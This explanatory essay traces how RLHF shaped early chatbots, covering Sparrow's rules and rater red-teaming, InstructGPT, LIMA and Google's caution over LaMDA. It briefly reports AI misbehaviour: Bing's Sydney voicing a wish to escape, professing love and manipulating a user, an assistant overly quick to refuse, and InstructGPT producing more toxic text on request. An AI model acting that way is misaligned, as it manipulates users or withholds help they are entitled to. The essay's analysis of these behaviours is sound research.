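DeepMind started much as Anthropic did. In 2021, its researchers turned Gopher, a large base model, into a dialogue agent with a handwritten prompt that showed an agent behaving well in a conversation with a user. They later did the same with Chinchilla, a newer base model with 70 billion parameters. In *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (September 2022), Glaese, McAleese and colleagues presented Sparrow, which they built from this prompted Chinchilla.

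Sparrow had a narrower purpose than Anthropic's assistant. It was meant to answer questions and follow-up questions, mostly about facts, and to show its evidence. The researchers broke good behaviour down into 23 rules. Some prohibited harmful responses, such as threats and stereotypes. Others barred Sparrow from offering financial advice or claiming to have feelings or a body.

Raters provided data through two tasks. In one, they read an unfinished conversation and chose the best of several continuations. In the other, they received one rule, tried to make the agent break it, and judged whether they had succeeded. Two raters assessing the same conversations agreed more often on whether any specific rule had been broken than on whether the agent had said anything harmful in general. Assigning rules also led raters to test some they might not have thought of, such as the one on financial advice.

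Each kind of data was used to train a separate reward model. The preference model scored how much people would like a response. The rule model took a conversation and the text of a rule as input and estimated the probability that the agent had broken the rule. This is the kind of instruction tuning that FLAN introduced, and because the rule was part of the instruction, one model could handle all the rules. Glaese and colleagues compared it with a classifier trained on the same few hundred conversations that produced only a single overall label. Given one conversation with a violation and one without, the rule model ranked them correctly 85% of the time, compared with 77% for the classifier.

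To reply to a user, the full version of Sparrow wrote eight candidates:

1. It wrote four responses without searching.
2. It wrote two search queries, and the software sent them to Google and took two results for each.
3. It wrote one response for each of the four results, using a passage of up to 500 characters as evidence.
4. The reward models scored all eight, and the user saw the best one, with the passage beside it if there was one.

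The score for reranking combined the two reward models:

$$\text{score} = \sigma(r - \bar r)\,\big(p_1\,p_2\cdots p_n\big)^{1/n}$$

*r* is the response's preference score and *r̄* is the average preference score on a separate dataset. The function σ again turns the difference between the two scores into a number between 0 and 1. Each *p* is the estimated probability that the response follows one of the *n* rules, and the last part of the formula is the geometric mean of these probabilities.

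An invented example shows how the formula trades appeal against rule-following. Suppose a cautious response scores one point above average and has a 98% chance of following each of 23 rules. Its total is 0.73 × 0.98, or about 0.72. A more appealing response scores two points above average but has only a 10% chance of following one of the rules. Its geometric mean is still 0.89, because its chance of following each of the other 22 rules is 98%, and its total is 0.88 × 0.89, or about 0.78. The second response ranks higher even though it probably breaks a rule, so reranking made rule-breaking less likely but did not forbid it.

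### Practising on itself

Sparrow's reinforcement learning also differed from Anthropic's. It started from a supervised model trained to imitate responses that raters had preferred and that broke no rules. The model then trained by *self-play*, writing the user's messages and search queries as well as the agent's responses. The software added each acceptable message to the conversation, which could then be the starting point for a later training episode. Conversations could grow to 12 messages.

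The first messages came from a public set of questions, earlier conversations with raters, and a copy of Chinchilla prompted to ask provocative questions. The reward was the preference score plus the average rule score, with extra terms that encouraged short, properly formatted responses. To save memory, the researchers trained only the top layers of the network, so that the models they needed during training could share the lower layers.

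When the researchers trained Sparrow on preference scores alone, raters liked its responses better, but it broke rules more often. Anthropic had found the same conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness. Sparrow broke the rules least often when the researchers added both the rule scores and the provocative questions, and raters still preferred it to the prompted model by a wide margin.

When raters tried to make the finished Sparrow break a particular rule, it did so in 8% of conversations. These attacks covered 18 of the 23 rules, and the results varied widely between rules. Sparrow did not improve on its baselines at avoiding stereotypes, insults, or medical and legal advice. Glaese and colleagues suggested that they had collected too little data on these rules, partly to spare the raters, and that web searches often turned up persuasive support for a bad answer. Reinforcement learning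 also made some biases worse. When a question didn't contain enough information to answer it, Sparrow became less likely to say that it didn't know and more likely to give a stereotyped answer.

### How much did reinforcement learning add to Sparrow?

Sparrow allows a rare comparison of a prompted model, a supervised model and an RLHF model built from the same base model. For questions that needed a factual answer, raters judged whether each response given with evidence was plausible and supported by that evidence. The table gives the percentage that met both criteria, plus or minus one standard error.

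| Model | Without reranking, or with two candidates | Eight candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted | 70 ± 3.5 | 71 ± 2.4 |
| Supervised | 57 ± 2.9 | 76 ± 2.2 |
| RLHF | 68 ± 2.7 | 78 ± 2.8 |

With eight candidates, RLHF beat supervised fine-tuning by two points, but the standard error of that difference is about 3.6 points, so it could easily be due to chance. The seven-point gap between RLHF and prompting is about 1.9 standard errors, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Glaese and colleagues describe the margins as 90% confidence intervals, but the sample sizes show that they are standard errors. True 90% intervals would be about 1.6 times as wide.

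Reranking made a bigger difference than RLHF here. It raised the supervised model's result by 19 points, which left little for reinforcement learning to add. In the middle column, RLHF is 11 points ahead of supervised fine-tuning, but the comparison isn't quite fair. The supervised model decided whether to search, while the RLHF model wrote one response with evidence and one without, and the reward models chose between them. The prompted model's 70% also makes it look better than it was, because the model provided evidence for only 70% of the questions that needed it. When the software made it search every time, its result was 61%.

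Reranking and reinforcement learning seem to have been partial substitutes on this measure, which fits Anthropic's rough finding that RLHF helped about as much as picking the best of 64 candidate replies. A lab could have got most of the benefit by reranking alone, if it had enough computing power to do so for every reply.

The eight-candidate column isolates the value of the final reinforcement learning step. The comparison is weaker evidence about whether human feedback was necessary, because all three systems with eight candidates, including the prompted one, used reward models trained on human ratings. The supervised model had also been trained on responses that raters preferred.

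It also covers only one quality of a good response. Raters separately compared each system's responses with those of two prompted models, one that always searched and one that never did. They preferred the RLHF model with eight candidates more often than any other system, and it was also the hardest to provoke into breaking a rule. Reinforcement learning therefore contributed more to Sparrow's appeal to raters and its good behavior under attack than to its use of evidence.

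An answer can be false even if a web page supports it. The researchers checked the facts in 100 conversations with Sparrow and judged about 80% of its answers true or mostly true. They added that anyone looking for mistakes could easily find them.

### What was missing from a public product

Of the systems built outside OpenAI, Anthropic's assistant came closest to being a usable chatbot. It took open-ended requests, followed a conversation over several turns and refused most harmful requests, though it was sometimes too quick to refuse. In April 2022 its main weaknesses were invented facts and evasiveness. Constitutional AI had largely fixed the evasiveness by December. Like ChatGPT at launch, the assistant could not search the internet.

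A less obvious limitation was that Anthropic cut off responses at 128 tokens, or roughly 100 words, during reinforcement learning. That is enough for a short email but not for an essay or a long program, so that training didn't cover the longer pieces of writing that many people wanted from ChatGPT. Anthropic could have raised the limit, but this would have required more computing and more reading by its crowdworkers. Judging by the gap in truthfulness and mathematics, its smaller base model would have been harder to fix quickly.

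Sparrow needed more work because DeepMind had built it for a narrower job. Half of its main test questions came from a public collection of requests for explanations, and the rest from conversations in which raters had asked for facts. The main tests included no requests to write a story, edit a letter or fix a program, and Sparrow's training rewarded short responses, which would have discouraged long ones. It could use only one passage of evidence at a time, and it often copied the passage word for word. Glaese and colleagues wrote that their rules needed to be expanded substantially before Sparrow could go into real use.

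Neither laboratory knew whether the general public would keep using its assistant. Paid crowdworkers had supplied nearly all the feedback, and BlenderBot 3 had shown how differently the public could behave. By the end of November 2022, Anthropic had an unreleased early version of Claude, and DeepMind had not yet opened Sparrow even to a private beta, which it later considered.

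## Was RLHF needed to make a chatbot usable?

ChatGPT differed from GPT-3 in its base model and training data as well as in RLHF, so its success doesn't show which of these mattered most. Comparisons using Sparrow isolate the effect of RLHF better, but they mostly cover factual questions. The most useful evidence comes from comparing general assistants that differ as little as possible apart from RLHF.

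### The same GPT-3 with and without RLHF

Ouyang and colleagues made InstructGPT by training their supervised model further with RLHF, and they tested both models at 175 billion parameters. Labelers preferred InstructGPT 73.4% of the time, which corresponds to a lead of about 176 points on the Elo scale that Anthropic used. The real gap may be wider, because labelers agreed with each other only about 73% of the time, and random disagreement pulls any result towards 50%.

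The models also differed in truthfulness. The table gives the percentage of answers on the TruthfulQA test that an automatic scorer judged both true and informative. The rows differ in the text that came before each question.

| Text before the question | GPT-3 | Supervised | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six sample questions with answers | 25.1 | 27.1 | 68.9 |
| An instruction to answer only when certain | 22.6 | 25.7 | 49.4 |
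| Both | 24.2 | 20.6 | 31.5 |

The supervised model was hardly better than plain GPT-3. InstructGPT scored higher than both in every comparison, leading the supervised model by 11 to 42 points depending on the prompt. In the first row, 51.5% of the supervised model's answers were true, but nearly half of those were uninformative, while almost all of InstructGPT's true answers were informative.

RLHF did not make the model less offensive. Ouyang and colleagues also had the models continue passages of text and scored the output for toxicity from 0 to 1. Without special instructions, the supervised model scored 0.21 and InstructGPT 0.23. When the prompt asked for respectful text, both scored about 0.20. When it asked for biased text, the supervised model scored 0.26 and InstructGPT 0.40. InstructGPT followed instructions better, including harmful ones. RLHF strengthens whatever behavior the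 labelers reward, and OpenAI was not yet rewarding refusals.

The InstructGPT results are the best evidence from 2022 that RLHF added something, but they don't show how good a model could get with supervised training alone. InstructGPT learned from labelers' rankings as well as their demonstrations. Ouyang and colleagues did not test how well a model would do if the labelers spent the ranking hours writing more demonstrations instead. They also did not compare InstructGPT with a model fine-tuned on the best of its own responses. OpenAI released a similar model later that year.

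### text-davinci-002 against text-davinci-003

That model was text-davinci-002. Its successor, text-davinci-003, used RLHF, and Scale's *How Much Better is OpenAI’s Newest GPT-3 Model?* compares the two. Scale had supplied the human feedback for text-davinci-003, so it had an interest in the result, but its findings were mixed.

In one test, the models labeled 250 Yelp reviews as positive, negative or neutral. With four solved examples in the prompt, text-davinci-002 got 91.6% right and text-davinci-003 got 87.2%, a difference of 11 reviews that could be chance. Without examples, text-davinci-003 scored more than 30% higher than text-davinci-002, and about as well as text-davinci-002 did with the four examples. This matters for a chatbot because the public does not put solved examples in its questions.

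The RLHF model was also better at writing. It could produce a rhyming poem on request, which text-davinci-002 mostly failed to do, and it came closer to a requested metre. Its responses to the same prompts were about 65% longer. When Scale asked for a one-sentence summary, the RLHF model used 42 words on average, compared with 23 for text-davinci-002. Scale found the extra text usually helpful, but it was a drawback for users who wanted a short answer.

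These differences can't be confidently attributed to RLHF, even though both models belong to the GPT-3.5 series. OpenAI released them months apart and warned in its index of models that it generally used the best data available at the time, so even models trained by the same method might have learned from different data. If the later model had newer data, RLHF would look more effective than it was. The exact starting point of text-davinci-003 is also unclear. Microsoft's *Is text-davinci-003 GPT 3.0 and different from ChatGPT, GPT-3.5?* quotes the index as calling it only "an improvement on text-davinci-002".

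The comparison could also be biased in the other direction, because text-davinci-002 may have learned indirectly from RLHF models. Even if it hadn't, people had rated its training examples, so the comparison is between using human ratings to select examples and using them to train a reward model. It can't show how a chatbot would have done without human ratings.

OpenAI preferred to build on the RLHF model. According to *A Comprehensive Capability Analysis of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Series Models*, the company developed gpt-3.5-turbo, a chat model for outside developers, from text-davinci-003.

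### How close did Schulman think supervised training could get?

In a 2024 interview, Patel asked John Schulman whether anyone could have made ChatGPT with OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. Schulman replied that with access to GPT-3.5 they could have made something fairly close, but probably not by fine-tuning once on human-written text. He said that even excellent human writing is hard for a model to imitate perfectly, because the model may not be capable of producing it.

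Small errors can also compound over a conversation. During supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to write the next message in conversations that have been good so far. In use, the conversation also contains the model's own messages, and an odd one makes further odd ones more likely. If each message had a 1% chance of sending the model permanently off course, about 5% of conversations would have gone wrong after five messages, and about 40% after fifty. RLHF trains the model on its own text, so developers can penalise such mistakes directly if the training includes long enough conversations.

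Schulman proposed repeated rounds of human editing, which address both problems. The edited text stays close to what the model can already write, and each round deals with the latest version's mistakes. He said this looked "a bit more like RL" and thought it could have got "pretty close" to ChatGPT, though it would have taken real work.

Schulman is well placed to judge, and he had little reason to play down reinforcement learning because he helped to invent PPO. However, he was giving an opinion rather than reporting an experiment, and he was talking about GPT-3.5, which other laboratories did not have. His answer suggests that OpenAI could have replaced RLHF, but that doing so would have taken more effort than collecting a few thousand good answers.

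### A thousand good examples

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) tested how well a model could learn to respond to people from a small number of good answers. They fine-tuned Meta's 65-billion-parameter Llama on exactly 1,000 examples, without a reward model or reinforcement learning. Their Superficial Alignment Hypothesis was that a model learns nearly all its knowledge and abilities during pretraining, and that further training teaches it which style and format to use with people.

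Three quarters of the examples came from websites. The researchers took 400 from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, 200 from wikiHow and 150 from a Reddit forum for short fiction. For Stack Exchange, they kept only highly rated answers of moderate length and removed any that were written in the first person or referred to other answers. They wrote another 200 examples themselves in the tone of a helpful assistant, and took the last 50 from Super-NaturalInstructions.

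Crowdworkers then compared LIMA's responses to 300 prompts with those of other systems, including Google's Bard and Anthropic's Claude, two chatbots released in March 2023.

| Other system | Other system better (%) | LIMA better, or no clear difference (%) |
|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-003 | 35 | 65 |
| Bard | 42 | 58 |
| Claude | 54 | 46 |
| GPT-4 | 57 | 43 |

LIMA's result against text-davinci-003 shows that a supervised model could match an RLHF model released two days before ChatGPT, but not that supervised training is the better method, because the two had different base models. Crowdworkers preferred Claude's response to LIMA's more than half the time, even though Claude was the smaller model, at 52 billion parameters according to Zhou and colleagues. This result favors reinforcement learning, which Anthropic had used to train Claude, but Anthropic had also used far more data.

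The researchers also checked 50 of LIMA's responses themselves. They judged half excellent and found that only six failed to do what the prompt asked. LIMA could hold a conversation although none of its 1,000 training examples was conversational, and adding 30 handwritten conversations made it much better at this. OpenAI's team had seen a similar benefit from training ChatGPT on conversational data.

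LIMA was weaker on safety. Its training data included 13 harmful or offensive requests, each paired with a response that at least partly refused and explained why. On 30 sensitive test prompts, it gave a safe response 80% of the time. It responded safely to only six of the ten prompts with malicious intent, and did worst when the intent was implicit. These are small numbers, and more refusals in the training data might have helped, but a public chatbot that responded unsafely to four in ten malicious requests would quickly have run into trouble.

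### Copying ChatGPT

Other developers in 2023 took a shortcut by training on the outputs of OpenAI's models. In March, Stanford researchers released Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter Llama fine-tuned on 52,000 instructions and answers generated by text-davinci-003. The project cost less than $600. In a blind comparison by five of its student authors, Alpaca won 90 times and text-davinci-003 won 89. Later that month, the group behind LMSYS released Vicuna, a 13-billion-parameter Llama trained on about 70,000 conversations that people had shared from ChatGPT. With GPT-4 as the judge, Vicuna scored about 90% as high as ChatGPT on 80 questions.

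Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested such copies in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* by fine-tuning models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on different amounts of ChatGPT's output. Crowdworkers rated about 70% of the copies' responses as equal to ChatGPT's or better. But on tests of knowledge, reasoning and coding, the copies closed little or none of the gap between their base models and ChatGPT, except on tasks that the training data covered well. They had learned ChatGPT's confident, well-organised style but not its accuracy. Starting from a larger base model improved the copies a lot, whereas training on more of ChatGPT's output helped little.

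If crowdworkers reward style and miss errors, evaluations that rely on their preferences are less reliable, and Zhou and colleagues' results may overstate LIMA's quality. Evidence in favour of RLHF has the same problem, because reward models learn from similar raters. Gudibande and colleagues' results mainly support the view that the base model limits what a chatbot knows, and that fine-tuning, with or without RLHF, does little to raise that limit.

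Alpaca and Vicuna are poor evidence of how usable chatbots would be without RLHF, because each learned by supervised fine-tuning on the outputs of a model that OpenAI had trained with RLHF. They show that copying an existing good assistant is cheap.

### Could a prompt have been enough?

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) went further than LIMA in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* by not training the model at all. They first compared Llama 2, a base model, with the chat version that Meta had made from it using supervised fine-tuning and RLHF. At each token of the chat version's responses, they checked what the base model would have predicted next. The chat version's token was the base model's most likely token in about 78% of positions, and among its top three in about 92%. Most of the differences were in style, such as opening phrases and safety warnings.

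URIAL is a fixed prompt that puts general instructions and three sample exchanges before every request. On about 1,000 test instructions, with GPT-4 as the main judge, strong base models with this prompt did about as well as their fine-tuned versions, and sometimes better.

The percentages understate the importance of fine-tuning, because the base model was continuing a response that the chat version had already begun, and a few words can determine the rest. If the chat version starts its reply to a dangerous request with a refusal, any competent language model can finish the paragraph. Fine-tuning may therefore change only one or two tokens in a hundred, even when it is the reason for the refusal.

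URIAL's success also depended on its base models. In OpenAI's 2022 test, GPT-3 with a few-shot prompt did much worse than InstructGPT. Lin and colleagues probably had a better prompt than OpenAI's, but their models had also been trained on several times as much text as GPT-3. URIAL's results from late 2023 are therefore weak evidence of what a prompt could have done two years earlier.

### Which of these results apply to 2022?

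Experiments from 2023 can mislead readers about what was possible in 2022 for two main reasons. A model may have learned from the outputs of an RLHF model, either directly or because the web already contained conversations with ChatGPT. It may also be built on a base model that developers could not have used before ChatGPT. The table shows whether either problem applies to each experiment.

| Supervised or prompted model | Base model | Did it learn from RLHF outputs? |
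|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's supervised model (2022) | GPT-3 | No sign of it |
| text-davinci-002 (2022) | GPT-3.5 | Possibly |
| LIMA (2023) | Llama, 65 billion | Very little, if at all |
| Alpaca (2023) | Llama, 7 billion | Yes |
| Vicuna (2023) | Llama, 13 billion | Yes |
| URIAL (2023) | Llama 2, Mistral | Possibly, through web text |

LIMA is the best evidence among the later experiments, because people wrote its examples and the web pages in Llama's training data dated from 2020 or earlier. Llama appeared only in February 2023, but DeepMind already had a similar model in Chinchilla, the base model for Sparrow. Chinchilla was slightly larger than LIMA's base model and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, about as many as the largest Llama. The websites that supplied most of LIMA's examples had existed for years. DeepMind could probably have built something like LIMA in 2022, if it had wanted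 a general assistant and had known that so few examples would be enough.

LIMA shows that its recipe would have worked, but not that researchers in 2021 were close to finding it. Zhou and colleagues knew what a good assistant looked like because they had used ChatGPT and its rivals. In 2021, researchers were still fine-tuning models on short answers from academic datasets.

### What does reinforcement learning add?

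It isn't obvious why RLHF should help, because a developer could train the chatbot directly on the human comparisons used to train the reward model, and passing them through a reward model can't add information. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) tested several explanations in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*. They found most support for the idea that a model needs fewer examples to learn to judge responses than to write them, just as it is easier to recognise a good summary than to write one. Reinforcement learning then only has to search among responses that the reward model scores highly. If this explanation is right, RLHF gets more out of limited human data, and a developer with enough good data could do without it.

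Other work suggests that supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning serve different purposes. In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) trained models on an arithmetic card game and a navigation task, then tested them under changed rules. Reinforcement learning improved performance under the new rules, while supervised fine-tuning made it worse. But reinforcement learning failed on models that had not first learned the required answer format through supervised fine-tuning. These experiments used a program to check the answers, so they are only indirect evidence about human feedback.

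Developers have reduced human data without giving up feedback. *ALMA* (2024) describes how researchers brought the Llama 3 base model close to Meta's chat version with about 5,000 demonstrations and 4,000 human judgements, instead of the usual millions of labelled examples. They used the judgements to train a model to evaluate responses, then used its evaluations to guide further training. This supports LIMA's claim that a good base model needs few examples, but the researchers still thought it worth training the evaluator.

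### Was Sydney a chatbot without RLHF?

In February 2023, Microsoft added a chatbot to its search engine, Bing, using a model from OpenAI. The chatbot soon unnerved some of its first users. According to Fortune (2023), it told Kevin Roose of The New York Times that its real name was Sydney, that it wanted to escape the search engine, and that it loved him. It also claimed that he was not happily married.

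Some people saw the contrast between ChatGPT and Microsoft's Sydney as a natural experiment. ChatGPT had gone through RLHF and was polite. Sydney was hostile or manipulative, and many guessed that Microsoft had fine-tuned an early version of GPT-4 on sample conversations, without RLHF, to release it quickly. If they were right, supervised training had produced a much worse product even from a stronger base model.

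There were reasons to believe that Microsoft's chatbot, Sydney, had been trained without RLHF. Microsoft had launched it about ten weeks after ChatGPT, and one of the company's managers had mentioned fine-tuning and automatic tests when describing the safety work, but not RLHF. Sydney also tended to get worse as a conversation went on, as one would expect from a model that had only learned to imitate. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, said that the more a user teased it down a strange path, the further it got from "grounded reality", according to Fortune (2023). Microsoft soon limited conversations to five turns.

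Later information confirmed part of the guess. In March 2023, Microsoft said the chatbot had been running on GPT-4. In June, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had advised Microsoft to slow down because this version of GPT-4 needed more training to reduce inaccurate and bizarre responses. The report did not establish that the missing training was RLHF.

The New Yorker reported in December 2023 that Microsoft had used RLHF on its version of GPT-4, with hundreds of workers choosing between pairs of responses. It is unclear from the article whether this happened before the launch or only after Sydney had made the news. The head of Bing was referring publicly to models with RLHF by the beginning of March, but this was after the news coverage had begun. So it remains unclear whether the model that talked to Roose had been trained with RLHF.

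Sydney is also harder to interpret because Microsoft's own conversation data or prompts may have shaped its character, however GPT-4 was trained. Microsoft told Digital Trends that Sydney was an old code name for a chat feature based on earlier models, which it had begun testing more than a year before. Before the official launch, a user had also posted an argument with the chatbot in which it already used some of the same turns of phrase.

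The other comes from Schulman, who told Patel that OpenAI's first fine-tuned versions of GPT-4 used the full set of methods behind its instruction-following models, then its main reinforcement learning project. Those versions were often impressive but sometimes gave "pretty unhinged outputs", so strange behaviour from an early GPT-4 is not a reliable sign that it was trained without RLHF. Sydney shows that a strong base model and a hurried launch can produce a bad chatbot, but we can't tell from it how much a lack of RLHF was to blame.

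### Good on average, or rarely bad?

Most of the experiments above measured which of two responses people preferred. This is a reasonable way to test helpfulness, but rare appalling responses have almost no effect on the result. Suppose two chatbots are equally good except that one gives an appalling response once in 100 messages and the other once in 1,000. If an appalling response always loses to an ordinary one, people will prefer the safer chatbot in only about 50.5% of comparisons. A test with 300 prompts, like LIMA's, would not detect the difference. But in a service that answered ten million messages a day, the first chatbot would give 100,000 appalling responses daily and the second 10,000.

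The case that RLHF was essential for helpfulness is weak. OpenAI found a clear benefit when it tested RLHF on GPT-3, but LIMA matched text-davinci-003 without RLHF, and Schulman thought repeated supervised training could have come close to ChatGPT. Truthfulness is a partial exception, since InstructGPT did much better than the supervised model on TruthfulQA.

Preventing bad responses is a different problem. Demonstrations can teach a model to refuse a particular request, but people can't write one for every way a conversation might go wrong. RLHF helps by letting the model make mistakes and then training it on feedback about which responses were bad. Sparrow's researchers found that this made their system harder to provoke into breaking rules. But RLHF works only if the feedback rewards the right behaviour, and InstructGPT became more likely to produce toxic text on request.

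Developers also had other ways to use negative feedback, such as LaMDA's safety filter and the method Meta later used to make BlenderBot 3x's bad replies less likely. A chatbot made by training GPT-3.5 on good conversations, with repeated rounds of correction and a filter, would probably have met the lenient standard for a usable chatbot. It would probably have made more false statements than ChatGPT and been easier to provoke into bad replies, and it would have needed more computing power for each reply if it relied on reranking. A start-up might have accepted these drawbacks, but they were serious for a company whose main product was a trusted search engine.

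## Why did Google, DeepMind and Anthropic not release their chatbots first?

Some people at Google wanted to take those risks. Daniel De Freitas had started the Meena chatbot as a side project while working as an engineer on YouTube. Noam Shazeer, who joined the project later, had helped develop the Transformer, the type of neural network behind both GPT-3 and LaMDA. Fox Business' *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening* gives the fullest account of how they tried to persuade Google to release a chatbot. The early 2023 article relied heavily on unnamed current and former employees, and the two researchers declined to be interviewed.

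### Google's refusals

By about 2020, De Freitas and Shazeer were telling colleagues that chatbots like theirs would revolutionise how people searched the internet. They wanted Google to give outside researchers access, tried to build the chatbot into Google Assistant, and later asked for a public demonstration. Executives turned them down repeatedly. Gaurav Nemade, the chatbot's first product manager, told Fox Business that the team had proposed a limited release of Meena, similar to OpenAI's release of GPT-2. The leadership refused because Meena did not meet the safety and fairness principles that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had announced in 2018.

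Google gave this explanation before ChatGPT came out. When Adiwardana and Luong presented Google's Meena chatbot in January 2020, they cited safety and bias as the reasons for not offering a demonstration.

The plan for Google Assistant got a little further, and the Assistant team experimented with using LaMDA to answer users' questions. More than 500 million people a month used Assistant for basic tasks such as checking the weather. Executives still refused to allow a public demonstration of LaMDA. Even the conversations with Pluto and a paper plane at Google's May 2021 conference were recordings that researchers had prepared only days earlier. When De Freitas and Shazeer took steps to leave, Pichai personally asked them to stay and keep working on LaMDA, but he did not promise to release it, and they left in late 2021.

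Google's executives had seen chatbots and AI research cause public controversy. In 2016 Microsoft withdrew a chatbot called Tay after users goaded it into supporting Adolf Hitler. In late 2020 Timnit Gebru, a prominent AI ethics researcher, said Google had fired her for refusing to retract a paper on the risks of programs like LaMDA and then complaining about it. Google denied firing her and said the research was not rigorous enough. Nemade told Kantrowitz, in *Why Google Never Shipped Its ChatGPT Predecessor*, that public relations was "always top of mind for leaders" and that Tay's failure was a lingering concern for the project. Executives also had to protect Google's search advertising business, which brought in most of the nearly $283 billion in revenue that its parent company, Alphabet, reported for 2022.

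A Google spokesman confirmed that the chatbot had gone through many reviews and that the company had barred wider releases for various reasons. The company's motives are less clear. Nemade has direct knowledge of the chatbot, but he stopped working on it in 2020. He is convinced that Google would not have released it without pressure from OpenAI, but he is guessing, since he took no part in the company's decisions about release.

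### Lemoine and the AI Test Kitchen

Blake Lemoine, the Google engineer who believed LaMDA was sentient, said that the company had considered releasing a version of it at its annual conference in May 2022. He said Google changed its mind after his conclusions began to cause controversy inside the company. Google fired him later that year, after he had published some of his conversations with LaMDA. It said that his concerns had no merit and that he had broken its employment and data security rules.

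Lemoine's account of the cancelled release has no independent support. He was in a bitter dispute with Google, and his version gives his own actions a large role in the company's history. However, it is compatible with Google's announcement at the conference of AI Test Kitchen, the app that let outsiders try LaMDA from August. The company could have planned a freer version and then settled for a restricted one. If Lemoine is right, Google's leaders were willing to consider a release six months before ChatGPT, so their objections seem less absolute than the earlier refusals suggest.

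Google's AI Test Kitchen limited LaMDA to a few narrow demonstrations, including one where it would talk only about dogs. This made an embarrassing reply less likely, but it also kept Google from learning what people would do with an unrestricted chatbot. Users of the dog demonstration had no reason to ask for help with a cover letter or a broken program, as OpenAI's customers were already doing.

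### What Google's leaders said later

The earliest explanations after ChatGPT's launch came in December 2022. At a staff meeting that month, employees asked whether Google had missed an opportunity, given that it had had LaMDA for a while. According to an account on Slashdot, Pichai and Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI research, replied that the company had similar capabilities and warned that moving too fast could damage its reputation. Windows Central's *Google won't make a competitor to Microsoft Azure-powered ChatGPT* quotes Dean as saying that factual accuracy was very important for applications like search, while bias, toxicity and safety were paramount for others.

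Dean gave much the same reasons almost four years later. In August 2026, Hindustan Times' *Google built ChatGPT-style chatbot before OpenAI, didn't release it because* (2026) reported his view that the chatbot had some safety problems and was not always accurate by the standards of search. SiliconANGLE's *Google reveals big shakeup in its AI teams as Jeff Dean leaves* (2026) had reported the day before that he was leaving the company.

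Dean's consistency is some evidence of why Google held back, and so is LaMDA's record of unsupported claims. People who had used tools built on LaMDA told Fox Business that the tools sometimes recommended restaurants that did not exist. Sloan, an outside user who had tried one of Google's AI experiments, told Fortune (2023) that it could seem very capable but kept showing that "it really has no idea what's going on."

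However, responsible caution is the explanation that makes Google look best. Dean's admission to Patel that Google had underestimated chatbots is more persuasive because it is less flattering.

Sergey Brin, one of Google's founders, said at a Stanford University event in December 2025 that Google had "messed up" by not taking the Transformer seriously enough and not investing enough in computing power. He said it had also been "too scared to bring it to people because chatbots say dumb things," according to Search Engine Land's *Sergey Brin*. Brin had little reason to invent a story that embarrasses his own company, but he had given up his executive role in 2019 and was not making these decisions.

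His two explanations, too little investment and fear, also apply to different periods. Too little investment helps explain why Google had no model the size of OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020. By 2021 fear was more important. LaMDA's base model was on the same scale as GPT-3, so too little investment doesn't explain why Google kept LaMDA in house.

Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, was working at Google when LaMDA was in development and now runs AI at a competitor. In July 2025 he said LaMDA was "genuinely ChatGPT before ChatGPT". ITPro's *‘LaMDA was ChatGPT before ChatGPT’* reports his recollection that about half the people at Google were "brutal skeptics" who thought LaMDA would always make things up, would never be safe and would undermine the search business. The other half thought it was the future of search. Suleyman was among those "desperate to try and ship it".

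ITPro describes Suleyman as still at Google when ChatGPT came out, but also says he had started Inflection AI several months earlier. Windows Central puts Inflection's launch seven months before ChatGPT's. So he is a good witness to the arguments of 2021 but not to Google's decisions in the second half of 2022. He also has reasons to remember LaMDA as better than it was, since a more impressive chatbot makes his decision to leave look more sensible, and he now works for Microsoft, which competes with Google in search. His claim also goes well beyond LaMDA's published results.

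### Was Google protecting its search business?

Google's current leaders mostly talk about safety and quality, while people who have left the company are more willing to mention the threat to its search business. Their accounts would probably differ in this way whether or not the threat was decisive, because companies don't like to admit that they held back a useful product to protect their profits, and employees of a rival have good reason to suggest it.

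Better evidence comes from 2023, when current and former employees told Fox Business that executives worried a public demonstration could hurt Google's reputation and its search-advertising business. These worries are difficult to separate, since people use a search engine only if they trust its answers. An unreliable Google chatbot could have harmed the business even if nobody stopped searching. Google's wish to protect its business probably played a part, but the evidence doesn't show that this would have kept Google from releasing a chatbot its leaders considered accurate and safe.

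Google's standards changed quickly once it had a competitor. According to Fortune, Google told one of its AI teams in an internal memo to prioritize a response to ChatGPT. In February 2023 the company announced Bard, a chatbot based partly on De Freitas and Shazeer's work, and said that people were so excited about the technology that it wanted testers to have Bard even if it wasn't perfect. Google may have improved the model in the meantime, but Bard still made false statements, including some in Google's own preview. The main change was that waiting had become riskier, so a large part of the obstacle had been a judgement about risk, which Google could revise within weeks.

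### The step that Pichai said was missing

Pichai gave a more technical reason in an interview with Stripe co-founder John Collison on the podcast Cheeky Pint, reported in The Free Press Journal's *Google Created ChatGPT-Like Tech First But Held Back, Says Sundar Pichai* (April 2026). He said that Google had conceived the same product as ChatGPT, called LaMDA, but had constrained it in AI Test Kitchen because it had no "end-to-end version which was RLHF-ed". He said the version he saw was "a lot more toxic" and that Google could not have released it at that time. He added that Google may also have set a higher bar than other companies because it was used to measuring the quality of its search results.

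Both sides of the dispute about OpenAI's importance can cite Pichai's remarks. The remarks support the view that chatbots were coming anyway, because Google had the idea, a strong base model and people working out how to release it. But by his account Google lacked RLHF, which OpenAI had spent years developing. If the lack of RLHF kept LaMDA from the public, then OpenAI's research provided what a cautious company needed before it would release a chatbot.

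Pichai's remark may not deserve much weight, because fine-tuning and a safety filter had already made LaMDA much safer without RLHF, and he did not say whether the version he saw had either. Even a small remaining share of unsafe replies could have been too much for him, since a product with Google's reach would have produced many of them. But InstructGPT had shown that RLHF is not a specific cure for toxicity.

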